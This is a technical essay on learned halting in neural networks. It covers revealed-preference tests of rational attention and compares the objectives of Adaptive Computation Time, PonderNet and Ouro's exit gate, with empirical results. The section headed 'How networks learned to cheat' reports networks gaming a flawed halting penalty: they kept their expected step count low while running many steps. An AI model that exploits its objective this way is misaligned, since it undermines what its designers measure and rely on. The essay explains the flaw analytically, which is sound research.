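An agent that stopped at 82% may still be a maximizer if it wrongly believed that another step would be useless. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats each answer sampled from a language model as a box in the Pandora's box problem, but with an unknown distribution of rewards. The paper notes that no single stopping rule can keep the loss below a fixed limit for every possible distribution. A sensible agent therefore has to assume something about how much better the next answer might be, and a researcher judging it has to decide whether to count a wrong assumption against it.

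Near-ties are a smaller problem. *Feasible Search Behavior* (2026) points out that Pandora can stop or continue when her best reward exactly equals the highest remaining reservation value, and that she can open equally attractive boxes in any order. Several behaviours are then optimal for the same beliefs, so a test should give little weight to decisions where the expected gain is close to the cost.

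### How revealed preference limits the excuses

Economists have long faced a similar problem with shoppers. They can't observe how much a shopper likes apples, but they can check whether her purchases contradict one another. If she buys apples one day when she could have afforded pears, and pears another day when she could have afforded apples, no strict and stable preference between the two explains both purchases. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces such tests to Paul Samuelson in 1938. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved which condition a finite set of purchases must meet for some utility function to explain them all.

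Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, extended this method to mistakes. They asked which patterns of mistakes could come from someone who chooses how carefully to look, weighing better decisions against the cost of attention. The researcher doesn't have to observe that cost. She needs to know how often the agent takes each action in each true state of the world, and she needs this for several problems with different rewards. Two conditions must then hold:

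- *No improving action switches.* Take all the cases in which the agent chose a particular action. No other action would have done better on average across those cases.
- *No improving attention cycles.* Suppose the agent exchanged its ways of looking between problems, using on each problem the attention it actually gave to another. No such exchange would raise the total reward.

The first condition requires the agent to make good use of what it learned, and the second requires it to have focused its attention in the right places. The behaviour is optimal for some cost of attention if and only if both conditions hold.

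An experiment by Mark Dean and Nathaniel Neligh shows how the second condition works. People saw 100 balls and had to say whether 49 or 51 were red. In each round, a correct answer earned a 5%, 40%, 70% or 95% chance of a cash prize. In the data from *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2026), people were right about 67% of the time for the smallest reward and 75% for the largest. If they had swapped the attention they gave to those two problems, their chance of winning would have risen by 5 × 0.08 = 0.4 percentage points on the small-reward problem and fallen by 95 × 0.08 = 7.6 on the large-reward one. The swap would have left them worse off, so the condition holds for this pair. If the two accuracy rates had been reversed, the swap would have gained them 7.2 points, and no cost of attention could have explained their choices.

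With the same numbers, the method can only place the extra cost of the more careful attention between 0.4 and 7.6 points. The cost must be at least 0.4 because people didn't use that attention for the small reward, and at most 7.6 because they did use it for the large one. Every value in between fits equally well.

*Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* adds a stricter condition for agents whose attention has a fixed limit. Such an agent can redirect its attention but can't increase the total, so it should never do better on one problem by allocating its attention as it did on another. In this experiment, the condition requires people to be equally accurate at every reward, but their accuracy differed between rewards (*p* < 0.01). In another experiment, where people judged the size of an angle, larger rewards had no clear effect.

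A satisficer that always stopped at the same level of confidence would be equally accurate at every reward. It would pass both of Caplin and Dean's conditions, because swapping identical ways of looking between rewards gains nothing, so passing is poor evidence against satisficing. The rise in accuracy from 67% to 75% is better evidence because it rules out a fixed confidence threshold, but the threshold could still rise with the reward.

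### Do neural networks pass?

In *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification*, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) applied the two conditions to 200 networks that sort small photographs into ten classes, such as cats and trucks. For each of five network designs, they compared 20 networks trained for different numbers of passes through the training images, from 10 to 200. They treated each network as a separate agent with its own utility function, and assumed that all 20 faced the same costs of learning. Every group of 20 satisfied both conditions.

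The test was lenient because the researchers didn't specify what the networks valued, so they could choose both the utilities and the costs to fit the data. They note that a single network passes automatically, and so does any group if one assumes that nothing has any value or cost. So they also measured the margin by which the data passed. Requiring all 20 networks to share one utility function reduced that margin to about a twentieth of its previous size, though the groups still passed.

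The recovered preferences also look unreliable. For the VGG16 architecture, the simplest utility function that fits the data puts over 100 times as much weight on recognizing trucks as on recognizing ships. With a slightly different learning-rate schedule, ships get about 12 times as much weight as trucks. Probably many utility functions fit the data and the method picked a different one each time, since such a small change is unlikely to have reversed the network's preferences.

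In *Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025) removed much of this freedom by using a known objective. They retrained a network that estimates the probability of pneumonia from chest X-rays, varying how heavily the training penalized missed cases relative to false alarms. They trained the network 400 times at each of three settings and averaged the results. Only about 1.3% of the 112,120 X-rays carried a pneumonia label.

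The network's scores fitted the first condition closely. When training puts 99% of the weight on pneumonia cases, the best score for an X-ray with a 50% chance of pneumonia is 99%, and the network's scores were inflated by about the right amount. They were the right scores for the penalty the researchers had set, but a doctor who read them as probabilities would be badly misled.

The data were inconsistent with the fixed-limit model (*p* = 0.001). After the researchers rescaled its scores, the network trained with the lowest weight on pneumonia did best under every penalty they used to judge the results. A learner that picked the best feasible way of learning would have found that solution under every penalty. But the differences were very small. Under the most lopsided penalty, the network trained for that penalty had a loss of 0.01370, compared with 0.01365 for the network trained with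 the lowest weight on pneumonia.

The data were consistent with the model in which learning is costly, because exchanging what the network had learned under different penalties wouldn't have reduced the total loss. Caplin, Martin and Marx note that the test could have failed, since any other assignment of the three results to the three penalties would have violated this condition. But when they repeatedly resampled the data, the condition held exactly in only 53% of the samples, so the result isn't strong evidence for costly learning.

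They call the inferred costs "pseudo-costs", since they need not correspond to any electricity or computing time. The network behaves as if some ways of learning had a cost. Training may instead work less well when the penalties are very lopsided, and the conditions can't distinguish this from a cost. Both studies also test how the network learned during training, and neither network controlled how long it spent processing a particular image.

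*Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proposes the same test for language models, partly because their self-attention layers resemble the selective attention in the economic models. The resemblance is loose, because although those layers weigh parts of the text against one another, they normally do the same amount of computation for a text of a given length, regardless of the stakes. Other studies have given language models budgets to divide or moral choices to make. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that the models' consistency varies with the prompt, the model version and the subject, and advises against treating a good result as evidence of a stable utility function.

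### A version for learned halting

With learned halting, researchers can set the penalty per token themselves, so they don't have to infer an arbitrary cost, but they need to test at least two penalties. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) states Caplin and Dean's result for an agent observed in two or more environments, and even then the result recovers only a range of possible utilities and costs.

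Suppose a reasoning model answers the same set of problems at two prices. At the lower price *c*<sub>1</sub> it uses *n*<sub>1</sub> tokens per problem on average and gets a share *a*<sub>1</sub> right. At the higher price *c*<sub>2</sub> it uses *n*<sub>2</sub> and gets *a*<sub>2</sub> right. A maximizer wouldn't gain by behaving at one price as it did at the other, so

*c*<sub>1</sub>(*n*<sub>1</sub> − *n*<sub>2</sub>) ≤ *a*<sub>1</sub> − *a*<sub>2</sub> ≤ *c*<sub>2</sub>(*n*<sub>1</sub> − *n*<sub>2</sub>).

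A maximizer must not use more tokens when the penalty per token rises. If it uses fewer, the accuracy it loses must be between the penalty those saved tokens would have incurred at the lower rate and the penalty at the higher rate. For example, if a model uses 1,000 tokens when the penalty is one percentage point of accuracy per 100 tokens, and 600 when it is two points, its accuracy should fall by between four and eight points. A fall of two points would mean that it used too many tokens at the lower rate, and a fall of 12 would mean that it used too few at the higher one.

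This test detects a system that responds to the price in the wrong way, but not one that ignores it. A model that always writes 600 tokens has the same accuracy at both prices, so every term in the inequality is zero. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy's data have a similar limitation, because the conditions compare each network only with the others in the group. To find out whether a model stopped too early, a researcher has to make it continue on some of the problems where it stopped. If another 400 tokens would raise its accuracy by ten points and their price is four points, it stopped too early, even if its choices are consistent.

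## What do the training objectives for halting in neural networks ask for?

In the metalevel decision problem, a policy's value is the expected quality of the final decision minus *c* for every computation. The closest equivalent for a neural network is a training objective of the form

average loss at the step where the network stops + *c* × average number of steps it runs,

which training tries to make as small as possible. The *loss* is a number that measures how bad an answer is. A network that minimized this sum would have the best halting policy available to it. Adaptive Computation Time, PonderNet and the exit gate of the Ouro language models, three influential designs for learned halting, each minimize something slightly different.

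In all three designs, the benefit of a further step is the reduction in the loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. A step that raises this probability from 60% to 90% lowers the loss from 0.51 to 0.11. If the network's top answer was already right, the reduction overstates the step's value to someone who reads only that answer. The designs differ more in how they account for the computation each step uses.

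### Adaptive Computation Time

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a *state*, a list of numbers, from each item to the next. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, let such a network update its state several times before it moves on to the next item. For each item, the procedure is:

1. The network updates its state and computes an output. A small added part, the halting unit, also computes a halting value *h* between 0 and 1 from the state.
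2. The network adds *h* to a running total and repeats the first step until the total reaches 0.99. Call the number of steps it has run by then *N*.
3. Each step before the last gets a weight equal to its halting value. The last step gets the remainder *R*, which is 1 minus the earlier halting values, so the weights add up to 1.
4. The network's output is the weighted average of the outputs from all *N* steps. The state it carries forward is a weighted average too.

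Figurnov, Collins and colleagues (2016), in *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks*, adapted the method to images and give an example. The first three halting values add up to 0.4 and the fourth step takes the total past the threshold, so *N* is 4 and *R* is 0.6. Training minimizes

loss + *τ* × (*N* + *R*),

where *N* + *R*, here 4.6, is the *ponder cost* and *τ* is a penalty that the researcher chooses.

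The objective includes the remainder, *R*, because training works by small adjustments, and a small change in a halting value usually leaves *N* unchanged, which gives training no signal about which way to move. *R* changes smoothly, and lowering it means raising the earlier halting values, which eventually makes the network stop a step sooner. Graves therefore treats *N* as a constant when computing the adjustments and reduces only *R*.

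The ponder cost is close to an ideal measure of computation. *R* always lies between 0.01 and 1, so the ponder cost never differs from the true number of steps by more than one. A network that puts all the weight on its last step has a ponder cost of *N* + 1, and each further step adds exactly *τ* to the objective. A network at the optimum of Graves's objective would therefore do at most *τ* worse per item than the best network that stops after some step and uses only that step's output.

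The weighted average fits the metalevel decision problem less naturally, because an agent in that problem decides on the basis of its latest belief state, not an average of all its belief states so far. Graves expected training to concentrate the weight on a single step, which would make the difference irrelevant. But the weight can stay spread out. In *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, Wu, Heo and Tan (2026) trained language models on a similar average and then let them use only the final state. Quality fell by almost as much as the difference between their smallest model (140 million parameters) and their largest (1.3 billion).

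Training may also fail to find the optimum. For each step before the last, the adjustment depends on *τ* and on how that step's output and state compare with those of the last step. It doesn't reflect what a further step would do, because the network never ran one. Suppose the loss on a problem is 1.0 after one step, still 1.0 after two, and 0.4 after three or four. With any penalty below 0.3 per step, the ideal policy stops after three steps. In Graves's experiments, the initial setting of the halting unit makes *h* about 0.73, so a network starts training with roughly two steps per item. The second step doesn't reduce the loss on this problem, so the penalty pushes the network towards stopping after one, and it may never run the third.

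Graves had no good way to choose *τ*, and the networks' behaviour was quite sensitive to it. He notes that a more principled choice should be possible where time and errors have a common measure, such as money. The metalevel decision problem assumes such a measure.

### How networks learned to "cheat"

In a footnote, Graves describes a more natural alternative to the ponder cost, which failed. It treats the halting value *h* at each step as the probability of halting there, given that the network hasn't halted yet, and penalizes the expected number of steps. Graves reports that networks trained this way learned to "cheat". They set the first halting value just below the threshold, kept the following ones at zero for as long as needed, and then set one high enough to stop.

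For example, let the first halting value be 0.98, the next eight 0 and the tenth 0.9. The network runs ten steps, because the total stays at 0.98 until the tenth. But these values give it a 98% chance of halting after the first step and a 1.8% chance of halting after the tenth, so the expected number of steps is about 1.2. The penalty is roughly an eighth of what it should be.

This alone would be useless, because the tenth step's output has a weight of only 0.018 in the average. The networks compensated by making the numbers in the last output and state much larger. If those numbers are 1,000 times as large as the first step's, the tenth step contributes about 18 times as much to the average as the first, so the network benefits from ten steps but is penalized for about one.

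The networks were minimizing the objective they had been given, but that objective was flawed because its penalty depended on the halting probabilities, while the actual running time depended on when their total crossed a threshold. With the ponder cost, the same network is penalized for 10.02 steps. A network that put all its halting probability on the tenth step would be penalized for 11, so moving probability to earlier steps still lowers the penalty, but never by more than one step.

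### PonderNet

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, returned to halting probabilities but dropped the averaging of outputs. After each step *n*, the network produces a complete answer and a probability λ<sub>n</sub> of halting there if it hasn't halted already. The overall probability of halting at step *n* is therefore

*p*<sub>n</sub> = λ<sub>n</sub> × (1 − λ<sub>1</sub>) × … × (1 − λ<sub>n−1</sub>).

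At inference, the network draws a random number after each step to decide whether to halt, and outputs the answer from the step where it halts.

An example network runs for at most four steps. Its probabilities of halting after each of the first three, given that it reaches that step, are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, and the remaining probability goes to the fourth. The losses are the same as in the problem above.

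| Step | Chance of halting if still running | Chance of halting exactly here | Loss of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The network runs 2.4 steps on average. Its expected loss, the first part of PonderNet's objective, is 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.76.

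Scoring each answer separately blocks the trick that Graves found. If a network has a 98% chance of halting after the first step, the first answer's loss gets 98% of the weight in the expected loss, and making the numbers in the tenth answer larger doesn't change that weight.

The expected loss also depends on steps beyond the next one. Lowering λ<sub>1</sub> reduces it if the loss at step 1 is higher than the average loss from continuing. In the table, a network that continues halts at step 2 half the time and at steps 3 and 4 a quarter of the time each, for an average loss of 0.7. This is lower than the loss of 1.0 at step 1, so training makes the network less likely to halt there. Under the one-step rule, the network would stop, because the loss is also 1.0 at step 2. PonderNet's comparison is the one in the definition of the value of computation, except that it uses the network's current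 later halting probabilities in place of the best continuation. As those probabilities improve, the two comparisons converge.

### Why PonderNet's penalty isn't a price per step

Banino and colleagues could have added *c* times the expected number of steps, which they note is easy to compute exactly. They argue that simply minimizing the number of steps isn't necessarily a good objective, and they penalize the network for departing from a chosen pattern of halting. The pattern is a geometric prior, the distribution that results from halting with the same probability λ<sub>p</sub> after every step. The full objective is

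expected loss + *β* × KL(*p* ‖ prior),

where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is the average of log(*p*<sub>n</sub>/prior<sub>n</sub>), weighted by *p*<sub>n</sub>, and it is zero only if the two are identical.

If λ<sub>p</sub> is 1/2 and there are at most four steps, the prior probabilities of halting at each step are about 53%, 27%, 13% and 7%. The network in the table has a divergence of 0.27 from this prior. A network that always halts after the first step has a divergence of 0.63, so its penalty is more than twice as large even though it does less than half the computation. If the penalty were instead a fixed amount per step, the network that always halts after the first step would have the smallest penalty.

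Writing out the logarithms shows where this comes from. Apart from a constant,

KL = log(1/(1 − λ<sub>p</sub>)) × (expected number of steps) − H(*p*),

where H(*p*) is the entropy of the halting distribution, a measure of how unpredictable the stopping point is. So the penalty does contain a price per step. With λ<sub>p</sub> = 1/2 it is 0.69*β*. But the penalty also includes a bonus for being unpredictable, which has no counterpart in the metalevel decision problem. Unless two choices are exactly tied, an ideal agent never benefits from leaving its stopping point to chance.

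The bonus changes which halting distribution is optimal. For given losses, PonderNet's objective is minimised when each *p*<sub>n</sub> is proportional to prior<sub>n</sub> × exp(−loss<sub>n</sub>/*β*). Banino and colleagues set *β* to 0.01 in their experiments. With that value, a perfectly trained network on the four-step problem would almost never halt at either of the first two steps, but it would take the useless fourth step a third of the time. Reducing *β* further doesn't eliminate the useless step, because it lowers the penalty per step and the bonus together. To approach the ideal, a researcher would have to reduce *β* while raising λ<sub>p</sub> towards 1, so that the penalty per step stays fixed while the bonus disappears.

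Banino and colleagues want the randomness so that the network tries different stopping points during training. This is a good reason, as shown by Adaptive Computation Time's failure to account for steps after its last one. They also point out that the divergence, unlike the number of steps, is in the same units as the loss. That is true, but the researcher still sets an exchange rate between steps and loss, though less visibly, by choosing *β* and λ<sub>p</sub>.

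### The exit gate in Ouro

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to much larger models. Its Ouro models have 1.4 or 2.6 billion parameters and run each token through their layers up to four times. After each loop, an exit gate computes a halting probability from the current state, as in PonderNet.

Zhu and colleagues train the gate in two stages. In the first, the gate and the rest of the model learn together by minimizing

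expected loss − *β* × H(*p*).

This is PonderNet's objective with a prior that treats all four loops as equally likely, so there is no penalty per step. Zhu and colleagues chose this prior because they didn't want a general preference for speed to influence what the gate learned about the difficulty of each token. The optimal gate spreads the halting probability over all the loops that give about the lowest loss, including late ones that don't reduce the loss further.

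Cost enters in the second stage, where they freeze the model and train only the gate. For each token, they measure how much one loop reduced the loss, count any increase as zero, and call the result *I*. They turn it into a target for the gate's probability of continuing,

*w* = σ(50 × (*I* − 0.005)),

where σ is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at zero. Training then adjusts the gate so that its probability of continuing, 1 − λ, matches *w*. The figure of 0.005 plays the part of *c*. If a loop reduces the loss by more than that, the target is above one half, and if it reduces the loss by 0.1, the target is 99%.

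This is a softened one-step rule, and Zhu and colleagues call the signal greedy. On the four-step problem, a gate trained this way is taught to treat the second loop as useless, although two more loops would cut the loss by 0.6. On average, though, Ouro's loops seem to have the diminishing returns that the one-step rule needs. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the accuracy of the smaller base model rises by 19 points with the second loop, six with the third and one with the fourth. The gain may still come late on some individual tokens.

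As printed, the formula trains the gate after loop *t* on the improvement from loop *t* − 1 to loop *t*, which has already happened, so it may not be even a one-step lookahead. *CHASE* (Yu, Matsuo and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to a different kind of looped model and uses the improvement from the current loop to the next, which is the proper one-step form. Zhu and colleagues may have meant the same, since they describe their signal as weighing the improvement from an extra loop against the extra computation. Using the printed formula amounts to assuming that a loop will help if the previous one did, much like the rough estimate Lin and colleagues used for their planner. On the four-step problem, it would favor running the useless fourth loop because the third helped so much.

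Even in Yu and colleagues' form, the targets favour continuing more than an exact one-step rule would, for two reasons. First, *I* can't be negative, so the target never falls below 44%, even if the next loop would greatly increase the loss. Second, when a loop's effect is unpredictable, the gate learns the average of the targets. Suppose the next loop lowers the loss by 0.2 on half of all similar tokens and raises it by 0.2 on the other half. The average gain is zero, so the ideal policy stops. But the targets are almost 100% for the first half and 44% for the second, so the gate learns to continue with a probability of 72%.

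In use, Ouro adds up the probabilities of halting at each loop and stops when the total reaches a threshold that the user chooses, rather than halting at random. Wu and colleagues point out that this rule doesn't produce the average number of steps that the gate predicts. The network in the table above runs 2.4 steps on average if it halts at random, but with a threshold of 90% it always runs all four, because the total after three steps is only 80%. The threshold is therefore a second setting for the penalty on computation, and its relation to *c* is different for every token.

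### When the gate changes what it measures

In the metalevel decision problem, the agent chooses among a fixed set of computations, but a neural network can learn its computations together with its halting policy. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) point out in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* that the halting probabilities in PonderNet and in Ouro's first stage determine both when the network stops and how much each step's loss counts in training. If the gate rarely halts after the first step, training does little to improve the first answer, and as a result training favors halting there even less.

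Zhu and colleagues say they added their entropy term because of this feedback. Without the term, later loops get more of the training signal, improve further and receive still more of the halting probability, until the model always runs the maximum number of loops. Wu and colleagues saw a similar drift in PonderNet-style models when the penalty was weak, and only a strong preference for early stopping made the early answers usable. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that gates stopped using some loops in three settings, including reinforcement learning, when nothing was in place to prevent it.

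Several different halting policies can therefore look optimal when each is judged by the steps its own network has learned. In a network that always stops after two steps, the third step may be worthless only because training never improved it. Such a network could match the ideal halting policy for its existing steps and still perform much worse than one that had learned to use the third step. The objective as a whole favours the better network, but training by small adjustments may not reach it.

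### Which objectives have the ideal as their optimum?

The table shows how many steps a network would run on average under each objective if training succeeded completely and the gate could tell three kinds of problem apart. The loss starts at 1.0 in all three kinds. It falls to 0.4 at step 2 in the first and at step 3 in the second, and it never falls in the third. PonderNet has *β* = 0.01 and λ<sub>p</sub> = 1/2. Ouro's first stage has *β* = 0.05, which Zhu and colleagues used for most of their training, and its second stage uses the gain from the next loop.

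| Objective | Gain at step 2 | Gain at step 3 | No gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, at any price below 0.3 per step | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| PonderNet | 2.6 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Ouro, first stage | 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Ouro, second stage, exit threshold 50% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ouro, second stage, exit threshold 70% | 3 | 3 | 2 |

PonderNet and Ouro's first stage run too many steps on all three kinds of problem, because both reward unpredictable stopping and penalize each step little or not at all. No threshold makes Ouro's second stage stop at the right step on all three. A threshold of 50% is right except on problems where the gain comes late, which is where the one-step rule typically fails. A threshold of 70% corrects that failure but adds a useless loop on each of the other two kinds.

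Adaptive Computation Time, the oldest of the three designs, isn't in the table because its optimum depends on how the outputs combine in the average. At *τ* = 0.05, that optimum could lose at most 0.05 per problem compared with the ideal. This is the strongest guarantee among the three designs, although Adaptive Computation Time's training method is probably the least likely to find its optimum.

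Only the sum at the start of this section has the ideal halting policy as its exact optimum. It requires the loss of the answer the network actually gives and a fixed penalty for each step it actually runs. *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (2017) comes close. It treats Graves's method as a rough approximation to a model in which the network stops as soon as its halting unit fires. Training can minimize the expected halting time directly in that model. A reward for a correct answer minus a fixed penalty for each token of reasoning would have the same form as the sum.

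Another way to reach the ideal is to learn the two values it compares, the value of halting and the value of continuing. The network in *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) estimates both after each round of computation. It learns them by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which the target for continuing is based on the better of the two options at the next step. If *c* were subtracted from that target, this would be the recursion for the metalevel decision problem, and gains from late steps would eventually be reflected in the estimate at the first step. The researchers found that the network did about as well without the estimate for continuing. Their released code halts as soon as the estimate for halting passes a fixed threshold, which makes the network a satisficer.

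## Do halting policies in recurrent networks put computation where it helps?

A network puts computation where it helps if it runs extra steps on the inputs where those steps improve the result. This is a weaker requirement than optimal halting, because a network could divide its steps well among inputs and still run too many or too few overall. Researchers can test whether a trained network meets it by making the network run more or fewer steps on particular inputs and measuring how the results change. In the second half of 2026, several groups did this for networks that apply the same block of layers repeatedly.

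### How much is there to gain?

In *Learning When to Think*, Rohit Salla and Simon Stepputtis give an example with four situations that an agent meets equally often. In three of them, one step of computation leads to a decision worth 1, and further steps add nothing. In the fourth, the decision is worth 1/4 after one step and gains 1/4 with each further step, reaching 1 after four. An agent that runs one step in the easy situations and four in the hard one averages 1.75 steps and always gets 1. An agent that ignores the situation when it decides how long to compute gets at most 0.86 on average with the same average number of steps, because three quarters of its extra steps occur in the easy situations, where they add nothing.

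Their theorem generalizes this. Suppose a share ε of situations is hard and needs *K* steps, and stopping earlier, after *d* steps, loses at least Δ(1 − *d*/*K*). The ideal allocation averages *b* = 1 + ε(*K* − 1) steps and loses nothing. Any rule that ignores the situation and runs no more steps on average loses at least

εΔ(1 − *b*/*K*) = ε(1 − ε) × Δ(*K* − 1)/*K*.

The right-hand side is largest when half the situations are hard, and it shrinks towards zero when nearly all are easy or nearly all are hard. Adaptive halting is therefore most useful on a mixture. The penalty per step can be the same for every situation. In the example, any fixed penalty below 1/4 per step makes the ideal allocation optimal. But the theorem assumes an agent that already knows which situations are hard, while a network has to learn to recognize them.

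### Training a network to stop and act

Salla and Stepputtis's method, Adaptive Internal Computation, uses reinforcement learning to train networks, mostly to control simulated robots. Before each action, the network runs a shared block of layers between one and eight times. After each run, or step, one output gives a probability for each action and another gives the probability of stopping. Training treats the number of steps and the action as a single decision, so when the outcome is better than expected, it makes the whole sequence of continuing, stopping and acting more likely. It also applies a penalty of 0.01 times the expected number of steps divided by eight, or 0.00125 units of reward per step.

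This is close to the ideal objective, but the training method doesn't penalize an action for putting the robot in a position that needs a lot of computation later.

After every step, the network also learns to predict its eventual reward. These predictions help shape its internal states during training, but the stopping decision doesn't use them. They would be a poor guide to the value of computation because all the predictions for a situation have the same target, the result of the action the network actually took. Suppose acting after one step always earns 0, acting after two always earns 1, and the network does each half the time. Both predictions settle at 0.5, so comparing them makes the second step look worthless.

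On twelve tasks, the trained adaptive networks averaged 3.3 steps. They earned more than networks with a fixed number of steps, tuned under the same limit of eight, on nine tasks, tied on one and earned less on two. They did less well against the best fixed number of steps under any limit up to eight, beating it on seven tasks and losing to it on four. In PickCube, a task in which a robot arm picks up a cube, the adaptive network earned 0.4926 with an average of 3.5 steps, while a network that always ran four steps earned 0.4911 and one that always ran eight earned 0.4741. Most of the adaptive network's advantage over the eight-step network may therefore come from running about the right number of steps, and little from where it runs them.

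To estimate how much better the stopping could have been, Salla and Stepputtis kept the trained network but replaced its stopping decisions with hand-made rules. The rules used simulator information about how difficult the moment was, such as whether the gripper was touching the cube. This "privileged reference" earned 0.6756 in PickCube, and the learned policy closed 9.2% of the gap between the eight-step network and the reference. Across the ten tasks that have a gap to close, the share ranged from −4.2% to 17.6%, with a median of about 5%. The 17.6% comes from a task with rare slips. In a separate experiment on that task, nearly all the gain came from learning to predict rewards and almost none from adaptive stopping.

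The privileged reference relies on estimates of difficulty, so a better allocation may exist. Salla and Stepputtis also didn't limit it to the same average number of steps as the learned policy, so part of the gap between the two may come from running more steps in total. But in PickCube they use the same network and differ only in when they stop, so the 0.18 difference in reward is entirely due to stopping.

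### Did the steps go to the right decisions?

Salla and Stepputtis also limited each network to a single step on the decisions where it had run the most steps, usually about 30% of all decisions. Average reward fell by 0.0894 over the nine tasks where the method had beaten its baseline. When they instead limited an equal number of randomly chosen decisions, reward fell by 0.0430.

This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the long computations had more steps to remove. In PickCube, cutting one short removed 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.5 for a random decision. Salla and Stepputtis therefore also cut random decisions until they had removed the same total number of steps. Reward then fell by 0.0776, only 0.0118 less than when they cut the long computations. By this measure, steps in the networks' longest computations were worth about 15% more than steps in randomly chosen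 decisions. On four of the twelve tasks, both drops in reward were large but almost equal.

These tests measure the total value of the steps a network took, but a good decision to stop depends on the value of the next steps. Salla and Stepputtis measured both in each phase of the movement for PickCube. The last two columns show the average change in the reward still to come.

| Phase | Share of decisions | Average steps | Acting after one step | Running two more steps |
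|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | 56.1% | 1.8 | −0.004 | +0.005 |
| Grasp | 14.6% | 5.7 | −0.061 | +0.046 |
| Lift | 14.6% | 4.9 | −0.047 | +0.038 |
| Hold or recover | 14.7% | 6.2 | −0.069 | +0.053 |

The network clearly responds to something related to the benefit of computation. It runs about three times as many steps in the phases where steps matter as in the approach, where they hardly do. But it stops earlier than an ideal policy would. While the robot holds the cube or recovers it after a slip, two more steps gain about 0.05 in reward and carry a penalty of 0.0025. The gain is about 20 times the penalty, if the reward in the table is on the same scale as the training reward.

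The policy also puts steps in the wrong phases. Acting after one step throughout the approach would lower the average number of steps per decision by about 0.45. Running two more steps on every decision in the last phase would raise that average by only 0.29, and would probably gain more than the cut during the approach would lose.

The gains don't diminish, either. During the grasp, the 4.7 steps after the first add about 0.013 each, and the next two would add about 0.023 each. A one-step rule can stop too early on this kind of problem. Training scores whole sequences of steps by their results, so it could in principle have produced a policy that continues for long enough, but it didn't.

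### A gate that learns nothing about reward

A simpler gate did almost as well, which makes it harder to argue that the network had learned the value of its steps. Salla and Stepputtis trained this gate's stopping output without reward, only to predict whether the next step would leave the action probabilities nearly unchanged. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot walks through a maze, the simpler gate scored 0.5208 and the original 0.5209. In PickCube they scored 0.4907 and 0.4926. The original used fewer steps, averaging 3.3 over the twelve tasks compared with 4.2, but the simpler gate had no penalty for computation, which alone could explain the extra steps.

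FourRooms, a navigation task with four connected rooms, was the clearest failure. The adaptive network averaged 2.4 steps and earned 0.951, while a network that always ran eight steps earned 0.973. Salla and Stepputtis tried 20 combinations of weights on the computation penalty and the reward predictions, and in every one the adaptive network did worse than a network with a fixed depth matched to its average. The shortfall was about two percentage points with ten times the usual penalty, and was smallest, at 0.7 points, with a tenth of the usual penalty. An ideal adaptive policy could always copy the fixed one, so the shortfall must come from what the network learned. It may not have learned where extra steps help, or varying the number of steps may have made it learn worse actions.

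### What a network computes and when it stops

Popescu and colleagues separated these two possibilities in looped language models. They use "trajectory" for the sequence of internal states a network passes through and "readout" for the rule that picks a stopping point. A good readout can't make up for a trajectory whose early states give bad answers. A learned gate usually affects both the trajectory and the readout, as explained in the previous section.

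Popescu and colleagues trained small networks with up to six loops on arithmetic problems with as many as ten operations. Some networks had a gate that was trained along with the rest of the network. Others had no gate, and training gave each loop's answer a fixed weight, for instance 30% for the first loop, 21% for the second and less for most later ones. After training, the researchers made the networks without a gate stop as soon as the best answer's score exceeded the second best's by a chosen margin. The table shows the average number of loops each combination needed to reach a given accuracy.

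| Training | Stopping rule | Loops for 95% | Loops for 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | same number for every problem | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Fixed weights | confidence margin | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Learned simple gate | the gate | 2.8 | never reached |
| Learned larger gate | the gate | 3.6 | never reached |

The learned gates ran more loops on problems with more operations, but this wasn't enough for high accuracy, because their networks gave poor answers at many of the stopping points. In one example, a network trained with a gate stopped after 1.6 loops on average and got 75.4% right. When Popescu and colleagues made it run all six loops, it got only 76.1%. Stopping early had lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, yet the network was much less accurate than one trained with fixed weights, which got 100% right after an average of 1.3 loops.

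Popescu and colleagues also froze trained networks and fitted new gates to them, so that the gates could no longer affect what the networks computed. A new gate worked well on a network trained with fixed weights, but did no better than the old gate on a network trained jointly with one. The weakness was therefore mostly in the jointly trained network's trajectory. Of the two ways they tried to train the new gates, the one modelled on the second stage of Ouro's training produced gates that stopped later without getting better results. This fits the earlier finding that Ouro's targets favour continuing more than an exact one-step rule would.

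The confidence margin is a fixed aspiration level, so the rule that beat the learned gates is a form of satisficing. It worked so well partly because the fixed-weight networks eventually solve nearly every problem on this task, so low confidence almost always means that more loops will help. On a task with many problems like the half-remembered date, where more computation doesn't help, a confidence threshold would run useless loops.

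### Does Ouro's gate stop at the right time?

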